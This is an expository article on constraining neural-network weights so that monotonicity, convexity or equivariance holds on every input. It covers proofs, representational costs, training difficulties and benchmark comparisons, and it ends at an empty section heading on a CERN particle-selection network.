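# Weight constraints that guarantee monotonicity, convexity or equivariance on every input

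## What a guarantee over all inputs means

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training sets so that the outputs fit a collection of examples. Training alone does not guarantee anything about the outputs on other inputs. For a few properties, though, the designer can restrict the weights beforehand, for example by forbidding negative weights or forcing certain weights to be equal, and then prove that the output has the property on every possible input, however training went. This is called a guarantee by construction. An unconstrained network, which has a comparable design but weights that can take any value, has no such guarantee.

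A neural network is built from units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the resulting sum z through a fixed non-linear function, the activation. A layer is a set of units that receive the same inputs. Each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs, and the last layer usually returns a plain weighted sum. The layers in between are called hidden layers, and their number is the network's depth. Without activations, the whole network would reduce to a single weighted sum. Mikulincer and Reichman (2024), in *Size and depth of monotone neural networks*, work with two popular activations. The ReLU, max(0, z), turns negative sums into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The threshold activation outputs 1 when z is zero or more and 0 otherwise, and a unit that uses it is called a threshold unit.

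A single ReLU unit shows how the signs of the weights can guarantee monotonicity on every input. Suppose the unit has two inputs, weights 2 and 3, and no bias. At the inputs (4, 1) its output is 2·4 + 3·1 = 11, and raising the second input to 2 raises the output to 14. In general, raising the inputs by any nonnegative amounts a and b adds 2a + 3b to the sum. Because both weights are positive, this quantity can't be negative, and the ReLU never turns a larger sum into a smaller output. So raising either input never lowers the output, whatever the starting values.

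If the 3 is changed to −3, raising the second input can lower the output. The output is 8 − 3 = 5 at (4, 1) and 8 − 6 = 2 at (4, 2). But the sum is −1 at (1, 1) and −4 at (1, 2), so the ReLU returns 0 at both points. Testing the unit only at points where the second input is at least two thirds of the first would not reveal the problem, because the output there is 0 and stays 0 as the second input increases.

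### Testing and proving

A test, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) puts it, checks one specific input and not the whole set of admissible ones. Clean training data don't close the gap. Suppose the data consist of three points, 0 → 0, 1 → 1 and 2 → 2, which rise as steadily as anyone could wish. The small network

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1) + 8·ReLU(x − 1.5)

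fits all three exactly, and at x = 1.5 its value is −0.5. Mikulincer and Reichman make the general point: the usual training methods can return a network that falls somewhere even when the data never do.

One way to encourage monotonicity is to add a penalty to the training objective whenever the output moves the wrong way. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto, 2025) calls this soft monotonicity and notes that trainers usually compute the penalty at data points, so it enforces the property only for inputs like those in the data. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) acknowledges that testing and simulation give no formal guarantees but still considers them crucial for critical systems. No proof is available for most of what people want from a network, such as recognising pedestrians, so people have to rely on testing.

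One can also train a network first and then try to prove that it has the property, but this is hard for arbitrary ReLU networks. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, proves that deciding whether such a network never falls as a chosen input rises is co-NP-complete, a result he notes was already known. A counterexample is quick to confirm once found, but no known method settles every large case in reasonable time. Building the property into the network replaces that check with what Wurm calls a "syntactic invariant", a pattern that anyone can read off the weights.

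### Three properties

A loan score is monotone in income if it never drops when the applicant's income rises and everything else stays the same. Wurm mentions that regulation imposes such constraints in credit scoring, insurance pricing and parts of clinical decision support. A function f is monotone if f(x) ≥ f(y) whenever every coordinate of x is at least as large as the matching coordinate of y. If the condition holds only for a chosen subset of the inputs, the function is partially monotone. This is the usual case in practice, since few people would require a loan score to rise with age or postcode. The definition only compares two inputs when one is at least as large as the other in every coordinate, so if one applicant earns more and another has held a job for longer, either may get the higher score.

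A bowl-shaped cost is convex. An example is a building's energy bill that is lowest at one outdoor temperature and rises on either side of it. The graph of a convex function never rises above the straight line between any two of its points: f(t·x + (1 − t)·y) ≤ t·f(x) + (1 − t)·f(y) for all inputs x and y and every t between 0 and 1. Convexity is useful because if no small step from a point lowers the function, that point is a minimum over all inputs.

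Monotonicity and convexity are separate properties. The square root is increasing but not convex, because its value at 0.5 is about 0.71, above the 0.5 on the straight line joining its values at 0 and 1. The function x² is convex but decreases for negative x. The ReLU has both properties, which is why so many of these constructions use it, and some applications need both. *Mixture of Polyconvex Neural Potentials for Parametric Hyperelasticity* (2026), on models of elastic materials, guarantees both by requiring convex, non-decreasing activations and non-negative weights throughout.

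If a photograph of a cat is shifted ten pixels to the right, a program that outlines the cat should shift its outline ten pixels to the right. This property is called equivariance, and it is written f(g·x) = g·f(x), where g is the transformation. Transforming the input and then applying f gives the same result as applying f and then transforming the output. A program that only answers "cat" or "no cat" should give the same answer wherever the cat sits. This special case, where the output doesn't change, is called invariance. *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Cohen and Welling, 2016) points out that g may act differently on the output than on the input, and that invariance is the case where g leaves the output unchanged.

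The transformations have to form a group, which is a set whose members can be combined and undone without leaving the set. Two shifts in a row make another shift, and shifting back by the same amount undoes a shift. Rotations also form a group, as do all the reorderings of a list. *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021), a long treatment of networks built around symmetries, gives the formal axioms and several examples, including molecules, whose properties don't depend on their orientation.

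### From one layer to the whole network

The proofs all work one layer at a time. The designer restricts the weights so that each layer has the property by itself, then shows that composing such layers preserves it. By induction, a network of any depth has the property.

For monotonicity, *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026) gives an argument a few lines long. If one input is at least as large as another, non-negative weights keep their weighted sums in the same order, and a non-decreasing activation keeps the outputs in that order, so the same reasoning applies to the next layer. The argument for equivariance is shorter. If f₁ and f₂ are both equivariant, then f₂(f₁(g·x)) = f₂(g·f₁(x)) = g·f₂(f₁(x)). The weight constraint for equivariance is that certain entries must be equal. Gavranović, Lessard and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, describe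 how this weight sharing follows from the equivariance equation when the layer is a matrix.

Convexity needs more care, because a convex function of a convex function need not be convex. For example, x² − 1 and z² are both convex, but substituting the first into the second gives (x² − 1)², which is 0 at −1 and 1 and rises to 1 between them. *Convexity in ReLU Neural Networks* (Gagneux, Massias and colleagues, 2025) states that the composition is convex if the outer function is non-decreasing as well as convex. Under this rule, the weights that combine the outputs of earlier units must be non-negative, while the weights that act directly on the original input may have any sign.

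Training has to respect the restriction. To restrict a weight's sign, the training procedure can adjust an unrestricted number while the network uses its absolute value, as in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026), or its square, as in *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling*. Every setting that training can reach then obeys the sign pattern, so the guarantee holds before, during and after training, even if the data are wrong.

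### What the proof covers

A guarantee covers exactly the property and the set of inputs named in the statement that was proved. Wurm's definition of monotonicity, for example, specifies the region over which the inputs range. For images, Cohen and Welling simplify the algebra by treating a picture as if it extended forever in all directions. They add that for real pictures equivariance to shifts holds only "up to edge-effects", since a large enough shift moves part of the picture out of the frame. They also show that an ordinary convolutional layer is equivariant to shifts but not to rotations, so proving the first property does not establish the second.

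A guarantee also does not make the output correct. A network that returns 0 for every input is monotone, convex and invariant under every transformation, but useless. The designer may also build in a symmetry that the task does not have. *Geometric Deep Learning* contrasts tissue slides, which a technician may well place under the microscope upside down, with road signs, whose mirror images can have a different meaning.

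### Sufficient, usually not necessary

A network can have one of these properties without obeying the restrictions. For example, a network with negative weights can be increasing, because applying one decreasing function to another gives an increasing function. Suppose one unit computes h = ReLU(5 − x) and the next computes ReLU(6 − h), so both weights are −1. As x goes from 1 to 2, h drops from 4 to 3 and the output rises from 2 to 3. Sartor and colleagues prove more generally that ReLU networks with at least three hidden layers and no positive weights can approximate any monotone function as closely as desired.

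Gagneux and colleagues give an example of a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of two units each. One of the weights between the hidden layers is −1, although the usual recipe for convexity forbids negative weights there. The function is still convex because wherever the unit with the −1 is active, the unit beside it is also active and has a weight of 2 on the same signal, so the combined effect is positive.

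*Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries* (Bökman and Kahl, 2023) gives a small example for equivariance. A network takes two numbers, its single hidden unit reads only the first, and its output weight is 0. Swapping the numbers never changes the output, which is always 0, yet the hidden layer treats them differently. Replacing the hidden weights with zeros gives the same function with layers that are all equivariant. The convex example can't be repaired this way, because Gagneux and colleagues prove that no network of the same size that follows the recipe can compute their function.

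### What the restriction costs

Excluding some weights may make it impossible for the network to represent functions the designer would have wanted. Other functions may need more units or layers, and training may become harder or slower.

A weight constraint can exclude functions that have the intended property. ReLU networks with non-negative weights are always monotone, but they are also always convex, so they can't represent a monotone function that isn't convex. Mikulincer and Reichman give the example of the square root on the interval from 0 to 1, which these networks can't approximate with a maximum error below 1/8, whatever their size. To see why, suppose a convex function N stayed within less than 1/8 of the square root everywhere on the interval. Then N(0) would be below 1/8 and N(1) below 9/8, so the straight line between those points would be below 3/8 at x = 1/4. A convex function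 can't exceed that line, so N(1/4) would be below 3/8. But the square root of 1/4 is 1/2, so N(1/4) would also have to be above 3/8, which is a contradiction. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) gives the limited range of functions that non-negative networks can represent as its reason for proposing a different design.

Sometimes a constrained network can still approximate the function but needs many more units. Mikulincer and Reichman construct a monotone function of d inputs that unconstrained networks of threshold units can approximate to any fixed accuracy, using a number of units that grows like a power of d. A threshold network with only non-negative weights needs at least e^(d^α) units, for some constant α above zero, to stay within 1/2 of the same function everywhere. This number eventually outgrows every power of d. The proof uses a well-known result that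 forbidding NOT gates has the same effect on the size of logic circuits. The function is an artificial worst case, so the theorem does not establish how much larger a network for predicting house prices would have to be.

Training can go badly even when a good setting of the weights exists. Because of the convexity problem, many monotone designs replace the ReLU with activations that level off at both ends. On the level stretches, a small change to a weight barely changes the output, so training gets almost no information about which way to adjust the weight. Sartor and colleagues add that starting values matter even more than usual with non-negative weights, since a poor choice puts units on the level stretches from the start.

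*A Tale of Two Symmetries* (Xie and Smidt, 2025) describes a different obstacle in equivariant networks. Training moves the weights in small steps, and once two units have identical weights they receive identical updates, so they stay identical. Such settings can form a wall that divides the space of weights the symmetry allows, and a run that starts on the wrong side never reaches the best solution on the other. This happened in small ReLU networks, on data generated so that a perfect fit was certain to exist. Dropping the symmetry restriction during training sometimes solved the problem, and the hidden units then transformed under the symmetry in a different way from the one the designers had fixed. The experiments were small enough to run on a laptop, and the theory covers only networks in which the transformations permute the hidden units.

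## Networks with only non-negative weights

The simplest and oldest way to make a network monotone by construction is to forbid negative weights. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) traces this method to a 1993 paper by Archer and Wang. The biases can take any value, and the activation can be any non-decreasing function. Common choices are the ReLU, the threshold and the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which rises from 0 to 1.

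### Why the output cannot fall

*Why do networks have inhibitory/negative connections?* (Wang, Powell and colleagues, 2022) gives the full layer-by-layer proof. It starts with two inputs x and y, where y is at least as large as x in every coordinate.

Suppose the units of some layer return u₁, u₂, … for x and v₁, v₂, … for y, with each v at least as large as the matching u, as is true of the inputs themselves. Take a unit in the next layer with weights w₁, w₂, … and bias b. Its sum for y minus its sum for x is

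w₁(v₁ − u₁) + w₂(v₂ − u₂) + …

Suppose x ≤ x′ in every coordinate. For any unit in the first layer, the weighted sums for the two inputs differ by Σᵢ wᵢ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ), which is non-negative because every factor is non-negative. The bias cancels in this difference, so it can have any sign. A non-decreasing activation preserves the order of the two sums, so the same argument applies to every later layer and the output.

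The constraint excludes every function that decreases anywhere as an input increases. Wang and colleagues give the example of the "exclusive or", which is 0 at (0,0) and (1,1) but 1 at (1,0) and (0,1). A monotone network can't return less at (1,1) than at (1,0), so its error is at least 1/2 at one of those two points. If such a network sorts points into two classes with a cut-off on its output, neither class can be surrounded by the other. In a network with three hidden units, making one weight negative is enough to compute the exclusive or.

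Most applications need monotonicity only in some inputs. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* summarises a recipe for this from Runje and Shankaranarayana (2023). The designer marks each input 1 if the output should rise with it, −1 if the output should fall, and 0 if either is acceptable. First-layer weights must be non-negative on inputs marked 1 and non-positive on inputs marked −1, and are free on inputs marked 0. All later weights must be non-negative. Raising an input marked 1 then never lowers a first-layer sum and, by induction over the later layers, never lowers the output.

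### The convexity trap

With the ReLU, non-negative weights also make a network of any size convex, because each layer takes non-negative weighted sums of convex functions and applies a convex, non-decreasing function to them. The network therefore can't represent diminishing returns, such as a loan score that rises less with each extra thousand of income.

The argument that these networks can't closely approximate the square root works for any target. Suppose that at a point c between two other points, the target is D above the straight line joining its values at those two points. A convex function can't rise above the line joining its own values at the two outer points, so it misses the target by at least D/2 at one of the three points.

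For the square root between 0 and 1, D is largest at x = 1/4, where it equals 1/4, and this gives the bound of 1/8 from Mikulincer and Reichman. The bound is exact because a non-negative ReLU network can compute x + 1/8 on this interval, and the error of that function is 1/8 at 0, 1/4 and 1 and smaller everywhere else. Adding units or layers can't reduce the maximum error any further.

### The maximum of two numbers

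Non-negative ReLU networks cannot represent every function that is both monotone and convex. *On the depth of monotone ReLU neural networks and ICNNs* (Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues, 2025) proves that no such network can compute max(x₁, x₂), which has both properties, or approximate it arbitrarily closely on the unit square. An unconstrained network computes it on non-negative inputs with two hidden units, as ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), using a single negative weight.

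The obstacle is a third property, which Bakaev and colleagues call an isotonic gradient. A function's gradient is its list of slopes, one for each input, and it is isotonic if raising the inputs never lowers any of the slopes. The slopes of a single ReLU unit with non-negative weights are all zero while its sum is negative and equal the weights once the sum is positive. Raising the inputs can switch the unit on but never off, so its slopes never fall. In deeper layers, a unit's slopes are non-negative combinations of the slopes in the layer below, multiplied by 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. Neither factor falls as the inputs rise, so the property holds for the whole network. At the kinks, where a slope isn't defined, Bakaev and colleagues use the set of possible slopes.

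The maximum of two numbers violates this, because one of its slopes can fall when both inputs rise. At (0.4, 0.2) the first input is larger, so the slopes are (1, 0). At (0.5, 0.9) the second input is larger, so the slopes are (0, 1).

These networks cannot closely approximate the maximum either, as the four corners of the square show. If a network's slopes never fall as its inputs rise, then raising x₁ from 0 to 1 must increase its output at least as much when x₂ = 1 as when x₂ = 0. The maximum rises by 1 when x₂ = 0 and by nothing when x₂ = 1. A network with an error of at most ε at every corner therefore rises by at least 1 − 2ε when x₂ = 0 and at most 2ε when x₂ = 1, so 2ε must be at least 1 − 2ε, and ε at least 1/4. The linear function (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1/4 attains exactly this error, so again no network of this kind does better than a linear function. Bakaev and colleagues prove the stronger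 result that the average error over random points of the square also stays above a fixed positive constant.

These networks can't represent inputs that substitute for one another. If high income or large savings would each be enough for a good loan score, extra income should raise the score less for an applicant who already has large savings, and isotonic gradients rule that out.

Bakaev and colleagues show that the three properties together are sufficient for piecewise linear functions of two inputs that scale with their input (doubling both inputs doubles the output), and that two hidden layers are then enough. With three or more inputs, some functions have all three properties but can't be computed by these networks. The constraint can also increase the depth a network needs. The nested function ReLU(x₃ + ReLU(x₂ + ReLU(x₁))) and its longer versions with n inputs need exactly n hidden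 layers if all weights are non-negative. Brunck and colleagues showed in 2026 that, without the constraint, two hidden layers suffice for every piecewise linear function. Input-convex networks, which allow negative weights on the original inputs, also need extra depth for some functions.

### Sill's minimum of maximums

A repair has to let the network's slope decrease without becoming negative. The minimum of several increasing linear functions does this. For example, min(2x, x + 1) has slope 2 until x = 1 and slope 1 afterwards. *Monotonic Networks* (Sill, 1997) builds a network on this idea. The first layer computes linear functions of the input with non-negative weights and divides them into groups. The second layer takes the maximum in each group, and the output is the minimum of these maximums. Maximums and minimums never decrease when their arguments increase, so the network is monotone.

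Sill proves that these networks are universal approximators of monotone functions that are continuous and differentiable. A simple construction makes this plausible. For each data point p with target value f(p), the network has a group with one constant function, f(p), and one line for each input j, f(p) + λ(xⱼ − pⱼ), with a large positive slope λ. Each group returns the maximum of its functions. At any data point q, the group for q returns f(q). If q is no larger than another data point p in any coordinate, the group for p returns f(p), which is at least f(q) because the target is monotone. Otherwise, some coordinate of q exceeds that of p, and the steep line for that coordinate makes the group for p return a value above f(q). The network's output is the minimum over groups, so it equals f(q), and a fine grid of data points gives a close approximation between them.

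Sill tested the network on predicting corporate bond ratings. *Monotone and partially monotone neural networks* (Daniels and Velikova, 2010) later extended some of his results to functions that are monotone in only some of their inputs.

Min-max networks can be hard to train. For any one example, a single linear function determines the output, the largest one in the group with the smallest maximum. With eight groups of eight functions, the other 63 have zero gradient on that example. Igel (2024), in *Smooth Min-Max Monotonic Networks*, argues that these zero gradients are why training often gets stuck in poor solutions. He replaces the minimum and maximum with smooth, strictly increasing versions, so that every linear function receives some update. The network keeps its ability to approximate.

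### Threshold units

Threshold units with non-negative weights can produce staircase functions, which are monotone but not convex. With one input, a single hidden layer is enough. Each unit switches on at its own point and adds its output weight to the total, so the output rises in steps of any chosen height.

With two inputs, one hidden layer is no longer enough. Mikulincer and Reichman require a network to return 0 at (2,0) and (0,2), and 1 at (1,1). Monotonicity permits any labels here, because none of these points is at least as large as another in both coordinates. Suppose a threshold unit with non-negative weights w₁ and w₂ is on at (1,1), so w₁ + w₂ reaches its threshold. If w₁ is the larger weight, 2w₁ also reaches the threshold, and the unit is on at (2,0). Otherwise, 2w₂ reaches it, and the unit is on at (0,2). The hidden units therefore add at least as much to the output at (2,0)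 and (0,2) combined as they do at (1,1). If the output is 0 at both of those points, it must also be 0 at (1,1).

This argument assumes that the output layer adds no constant. Adding one changes the answer for these three points, although Mikulincer and Reichman call the general case straightforward. One unit that switches on at x₁ ≥ 1, another that switches on at x₂ ≥ 1 and an output constant of −1 together give 0, 0 and 1, as required. The theorem still holds if we add a fourth point, (0,0) with label 0. A unit that is on at (0,0) is on at all four points, so for any constant the outputs at (2,0) and (0,2) add up to at least the sum of the outputs at (1,1) and (0,0). The labels would then require 0 ≥ 1. The same change works for their version with more than two inputs.

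Mikulincer and Reichman also mention an earlier result by Daniels and Velikova, who found a monotone function of two inputs that no network with one hidden layer of sigmoids and non-negative weights can approximate to within 1/8. Daniels and Velikova also showed that threshold networks can approximate every monotone function, but their construction uses as many hidden layers as inputs.

Mikulincer and Reichman use only three hidden layers, regardless of the number of inputs. Suppose n data points in d dimensions have labels consistent with monotonicity and are listed in order of increasing label.

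1. The first hidden layer has dn units. Each compares one coordinate of the input with the same coordinate of one data point and is on if the input's is at least as large.
2. The second hidden layer has n units. Unit i is on only if all d comparisons with data point i succeeded, that is, if the input is at least as large as that point in every coordinate.
3. The third hidden layer also has n units. Unit i is on if any second-layer unit from i upwards is on.

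The output weight of the i-th unit in the third layer is the i-th label minus the previous label. If the input is data point j, second-layer unit j is on and all later ones are off, because a point can't dominate a later one in the list. Third-layer units 1 to j are then on, and their weights add up to the j-th label. All the weights are non-negative, and the network has dn + 2n units.

For the three points above, that makes 12 units, but only a few matter. The first layer checks x₁ ≥ 1 and x₂ ≥ 1 separately, and the second layer activates only if both hold. At (2,0), the large x₁ can't compensate for x₂ being too small, whereas it could when one unit took a weighted sum of the two.

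An exact fit at the data points leads to approximation everywhere. If the data points form a fine grid and are labeled with the target's values, any other input lies between a lower and an upper corner of its grid cell. The network and the target are both monotone, so at that input both lie between the target's values at the two corners. If the grid is fine enough, those values differ by at most ε, and so do the network and the target. It is an open question whether two hidden layers would be enough.

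### The price in size

The number of units in the grid construction grows quickly with the number of inputs d. If the target changes by at most L per unit of distance, the construction uses (d + 2)(L√d/ε)^d units to reach an error of ε. With L = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is 800 units for two inputs and about 10¹⁶ for ten. This is only an upper bound for arbitrary monotone functions, and a particular function may need far fewer.

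Mikulincer and Reichman also prove lower bounds. If n points form a chain, each at least as large as the one before, and consecutive labels differ, then each point after the first must switch on at least one first-layer unit that its predecessor left off. Units never switch off along the chain, so the first layer needs at least n − 1 units. Their lemma states n, but the first point may leave every unit off, so the proof supports only n − 1. Without the constraint, threshold networks can fit n well-separated points using a number of units proportional to √n. For 10,000 points, the constrained network needs at least 9,999 units, and an unconstrained one needs some constant times 100.

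In the largest gap that Mikulincer and Reichman show, networks with non-negative weights need exponentially many units, while unconstrained networks need only polynomially many. The construction starts from a function that Éva Tardos introduced in the 1980s. Its inputs are zeros and ones that mark which pairs of points in a graph are connected, and its value is a whole number that never falls when someone adds a connection. To extend the function to fractional inputs, they treat each input as the probability that its connection is present and average the function's value over the resulting random graphs. The extended function is still monotone.

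If a small non-negative network approximated this function with error below 1/2, rounding its output on inputs of zeros and ones would give Tardos's function exactly. A modest circuit of AND and OR gates can replace each threshold unit with non-negative weights, so the whole network would become a fairly small circuit without NOT gates. Razborov, Alon and Boppana, and Tardos had already shown that no such circuit exists for functions of this kind. Circuits with NOT gates compute Tardos's function efficiently, and an unconstrained network can imitate such a circuit on polynomially many sampled graphs and average the results.

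### Activations that level off on opposite sides

Threshold units are flat everywhere except at the jump, so gradient-based training can't adjust the weights that feed them. In practice, designers instead use sigmoids or other activations that level off at both ends. Networks built from these can only produce outputs within a fixed range. Sartor and colleagues point out that they can't continue a rising trend beyond the data.

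Their own repair keeps the ReLU and adds its mirror image, min(0, z), which rises up to zero and is flat afterwards. Both functions are non-decreasing, so the monotone proof still applies. The ReLU is flat on the left and the mirror image on the right, and together they make a step. Take

ReLU(min(0, αx − 0.5) + 1)

with a large positive α. For x above 0.5/α the inner minimum is 0 and the output is 1. For x below −0.5/α the sum inside the ReLU is negative and the output is 0. In between the output climbs in a straight line, and as α grows the ramp approaches a threshold.

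Replacing every threshold layer of Mikulincer and Reichman's network with such a pair would give six hidden layers. Sartor and colleagues prove that three are enough, provided the activations are non-decreasing and level off on alternating sides from one layer to the next. They again order the data points by target value. If q has a higher target than p, monotonicity requires q to exceed p in at least one input, and a first-layer unit can separate the two there. A second-layer unit combines these cuts into a region that contains p and no point with a higher target. Third-layer units then mark the points outside the regions of all points with lower targets, and the output adds up the increments.

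Alternating the activations allows a layer to combine conditions. Suppose every unit in one layer returns 0 when its condition holds and a negative number when it doesn't. A sum of these outputs with positive weights is 0 only if all the conditions hold. The first layer needs an activation that never exceeds zero and is flat on the right, such as the ReLU's mirror image, min(x, 0). The next layer needs one that is flat below zero, such as the ReLU. Two ReLU layers in a row can't combine conditions in this way.

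The same theorem explains the surprising fact that ReLU networks with no positive weights can approximate every monotone function. Let |V| and |W| be the absolute values of the weights in two consecutive layers. The first layer then computes ReLU(−|W|x + b), and the next multiplies the result by −|V|. Moving the minus sign inwards gives

−|V|·ReLU(−|W|x + b) = |V|·min(0, |W|x − b).

Two non-positive layers with a ReLU between them equal two non-negative layers with the ReLU's mirror image between them. A ReLU network with non-positive weights and three hidden layers has four layers of weights, counting the output. Replacing the first two layers and the last two with their non-negative equivalents makes all the weights non-negative, and the activations become mirror image, ReLU, mirror image. These alternate, so the theorem applies.

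The small network ReLU(6 − ReLU(5 − x)) equals x + 1 from −1 to 5 and then stays at 6, a bend that non-negative ReLU networks cannot produce. The number of weight layers has to be even, because an odd number of sign reversals would make the output fall as x rises. The theorem also covers other activations that level off on at least one side. Sartor and colleagues leave open whether an activation that levels off on neither side, such as a ReLU with a small slope for negative sums, could work.

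To avoid choosing a pattern by hand, they propose a layer in which the sign of each weight selects the activation. The layer splits its weights into a positive part W⁺ and a negative part W⁻ and computes

W⁺·σ(x) + W⁻·σ(−x) + b,

where σ is a non-decreasing activation. The first term never falls because W⁺ is non-negative and σ(x) never falls. In the second, σ(−x) never rises, and multiplying by non-positive weights turns that around. The weights can therefore take any value, and the guarantee comes from how the layer uses them. A naive implementation needs a second matrix multiplication, although Sartor and colleagues saw no slowdown in the networks they tested.

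### Keeping the signs during training

Designs that restrict the weights must keep them non-negative during training. The most direct method is clipping, which resets any negative weights to zero after each training step. The network is monotone after every reset, but the reset undoes part of the step.

Most recent work instead uses the absolute value or the square of a free number w. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) uses the square to model the probability that a patient has had a given event by time t, which can't fall as t increases. The stated reason for using w² rather than |w| is that |w| has no derivative at zero, and a differentiable function converges better in training. However, the derivative of w² is 2w, so a weight near zero barely moves in training. Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, use the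 exponential e^w, which is always positive, but warn that it can become numerically unstable for large w.

All of these methods disrupt weight initialization. Standard recipes draw initial weights symmetrically around zero, so positive and negative terms mostly cancel. For example, in a sigmoid network with 128 units per layer, a common recipe draws weights between about −0.153 and 0.153. If the first hidden layer's outputs are around 0.5, the sums in the second layer typically lie within about 0.5 of zero, where the sigmoid is steep. Taking absolute values of the weights removes this cancellation, and those sums rise to about 4.9. The sigmoid's slope there is 0.007, compared with a maximum of 0.25. In the third layer the sums reach about 9.7 and the slope is 0.00006. Backpropagation multiplies these slopes together, so the first layers receive almost no gradient.

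Sartor and colleagues measured the effect on networks of this width before training, averaging over 20 random starts. With non-negative weights and sigmoids, the average derivative of the output with respect to the weights fell from 0.0019 at four hidden layers to 0.00099 at ten. With non-negative weights and ReLUs, it grew from 3.54 to 3,311. With the layer in which the sign selects the activation, it grew from 0.010 to 1.259, which is still a large change but more manageable.

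ReLU networks with non-positive weights can be dead at initialization. If all biases start at zero and the inputs are non-negative, every first-layer sum is zero or below, so every unit returns 0 and no gradient passes through. If the inputs are negative, the first layer's outputs are non-negative, so the second layer returns 0 instead. Sartor and colleagues acknowledge that their universal approximation theorem doesn't mean these networks are easy to train.

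### Benchmark scores

Papers on monotone networks share a small set of test problems, most of them partially monotone.

- COMPAS consists of criminal records with 13 features, 4 of them monotone.
- Loan Defaulter has 28 features, 5 of them monotone.
- Heart Disease has 13 features, 2 of them monotone.
- Blog Feedback asks for the number of comments a post receives within 24 hours. It has 280 features, only 8 of them monotone.
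- Auto MPG asks for a car's fuel economy from 7 features, 3 of them monotone.

The table gives accuracy for the first three, where higher is better, and prediction error for the last two, where lower is better.

| Monotone network | COMPAS | Loan Defaulter | Heart Disease | Blog Feedback | Auto MPG | Scores from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative weights, sigmoids | 69.3% | 65.2% | 89% | 0.154 | 10.31 | Sartor and colleagues |
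| Min-max | 67.8% | 64.9% | 75% | 0.163 | 10.14 | Sartor and colleagues |
| Runje and Shankaranarayana's design | 69.2% | 65.3% | 89% | 0.154 | 8.37 | Sartor and colleagues |
| Sign selects the activation | 69.5% | 65.4% | 94% | 0.149 | 7.34 | Sartor and colleagues |
| Smooth min-max | 69.5% | 65.4% | 88.5% | 0.192 | 7.51 | Krasnov and colleagues |
| Monotone Kolmogorov–Arnold | 69.6% | 65.5% | 89.6% | 0.154 | 6.7 | Krasnov and colleagues |

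The plain network with non-negative weights and sigmoids is the oldest design in the table, apart from its training tools, but it still performs well. It trails the best score by 0.3 percentage points on COMPAS and by about the same on Loan Defaulter. The newer designs gain more on Heart Disease and Auto MPG, but those margins are uncertain. Krasnov and colleagues report their Auto MPG error as 6.7 ± 4.2 and say this rules out a statistically significant comparison. The two papers also give different Blog Feedback errors for Runje and Shankaranarayana's network, 0.154 and 0.156, a difference about as large as many of the gaps between methods.

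Neither paper's table for these datasets includes an unconstrained network, so the scores can't show how much the guarantee reduces performance. Both papers also list a method that uses a solver to certify ordinary networks after training, and another that bounds how fast a network's output can change. Both methods score close to the others.

The comparisons with unconstrained networks come from artificial problems. Sartor and colleagues trained four networks on cos(x) + x, which never decreases but is flat at several points. The ReLU network with non-negative weights failed, as expected, because it can only represent convex functions. The sigmoid version learned the function slowly. The network whose weight signs select the activation learned fastest of the monotone designs and, with 256 units per layer, nearly matched the unconstrained network.

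Krasnov and colleagues built a monotone version of the Kolmogorov–Arnold network, which places an adjustable curve on every connection instead of a fixed activation in every unit. Their version requires every curve to rise and every weight to be positive. They compared it with the ordinary version on random monotone polynomials whose values lie between 0 and 1. With two inputs, the error was 0.01 for the monotone network and 0.02 for the ordinary one. With four inputs, the errors were 0.01 and 105.12, and with six they were 0.05 and 16,063. Always guessing 0.5 would give an error of at most 0.25, so the ordinary network failed with four and six inputs, and these figures exaggerate how much the constraint would help a network that trained properly.

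In a second experiment on synthetic data, Krasnov and colleagues generated small images of elliptical spots whose pixels all brighten as three hidden quantities (width, height and intensity) rise. Each network compressed an image to three numbers and rebuilt it. The monotone network had a higher reconstruction error than an ordinary one, 12.1 against 3.7, but its three numbers followed the hidden quantities much more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.83 against 0.40. The dataset favours the constraint because it was built to be monotone.

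Krasnov and colleagues also ask how much monotonicity limits a network when the task has no natural order, as in recognising handwritten digits. Any smooth function is the difference of two increasing ones, as sin x equals (x + sin x) − x. A monotone network can therefore store both parts as separate features and leave the subtraction to whatever uses them. They use this idea to prove that if a feature extractor sorts a dataset into ball-shaped clusters, a monotone one with at most twice as many features can produce the same clusters. The theorem does not establish whether training will find it. In their tests on the digits of MNIST and on measurements of dry beans, an unconstrained network was more accurate than a monotone network with the same number of features but less accurate than one with twice as many. On the MAGIC telescope data, the monotone network was better even at equal size.

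Tan (2026), in *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility*, argues that comparing constrained with unconstrained models is often the wrong test, because an unconstrained model isn't an option if regulators or the lender would reject it. Lenders already turn a borrower's history into hand-made statistics, such as trailing averages and counts of breaches, and feed them to decision trees that support monotone constraints. That whole pipeline is monotone, so it is the baseline a monotone network has to beat.

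Tan's network reads the history in order and keeps two running numbers, a weighted average that favours recent values and the highest level so far. On synthetic data, Tan reports that it performed as well as unconstrained sequence models or slightly worse. The unconstrained models violated monotonicity, as did models trained with a monotonicity penalty. Tan's network is still guaranteed to be monotonic when parts of it are randomly switched off to estimate uncertainty, because the remaining terms are still non-negative.

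The learned average improved only slightly on the hand-made pipeline. Tan measures the gains with the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a risky case above a safe one. The AUC rose by up to 0.019 where the analyst's statistics covered the relevant time scale badly, and otherwise the two methods were about equal. The learned average couldn't reproduce a statistic such as the longest unbroken run above a limit until Tan added a separate monotone component for it. When inputs went beyond the range of the training data, the trees' scores stopped changing, while a strictly increasing network still ranked the cases.

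## The particle-selection network at CERN's LHCb experiment

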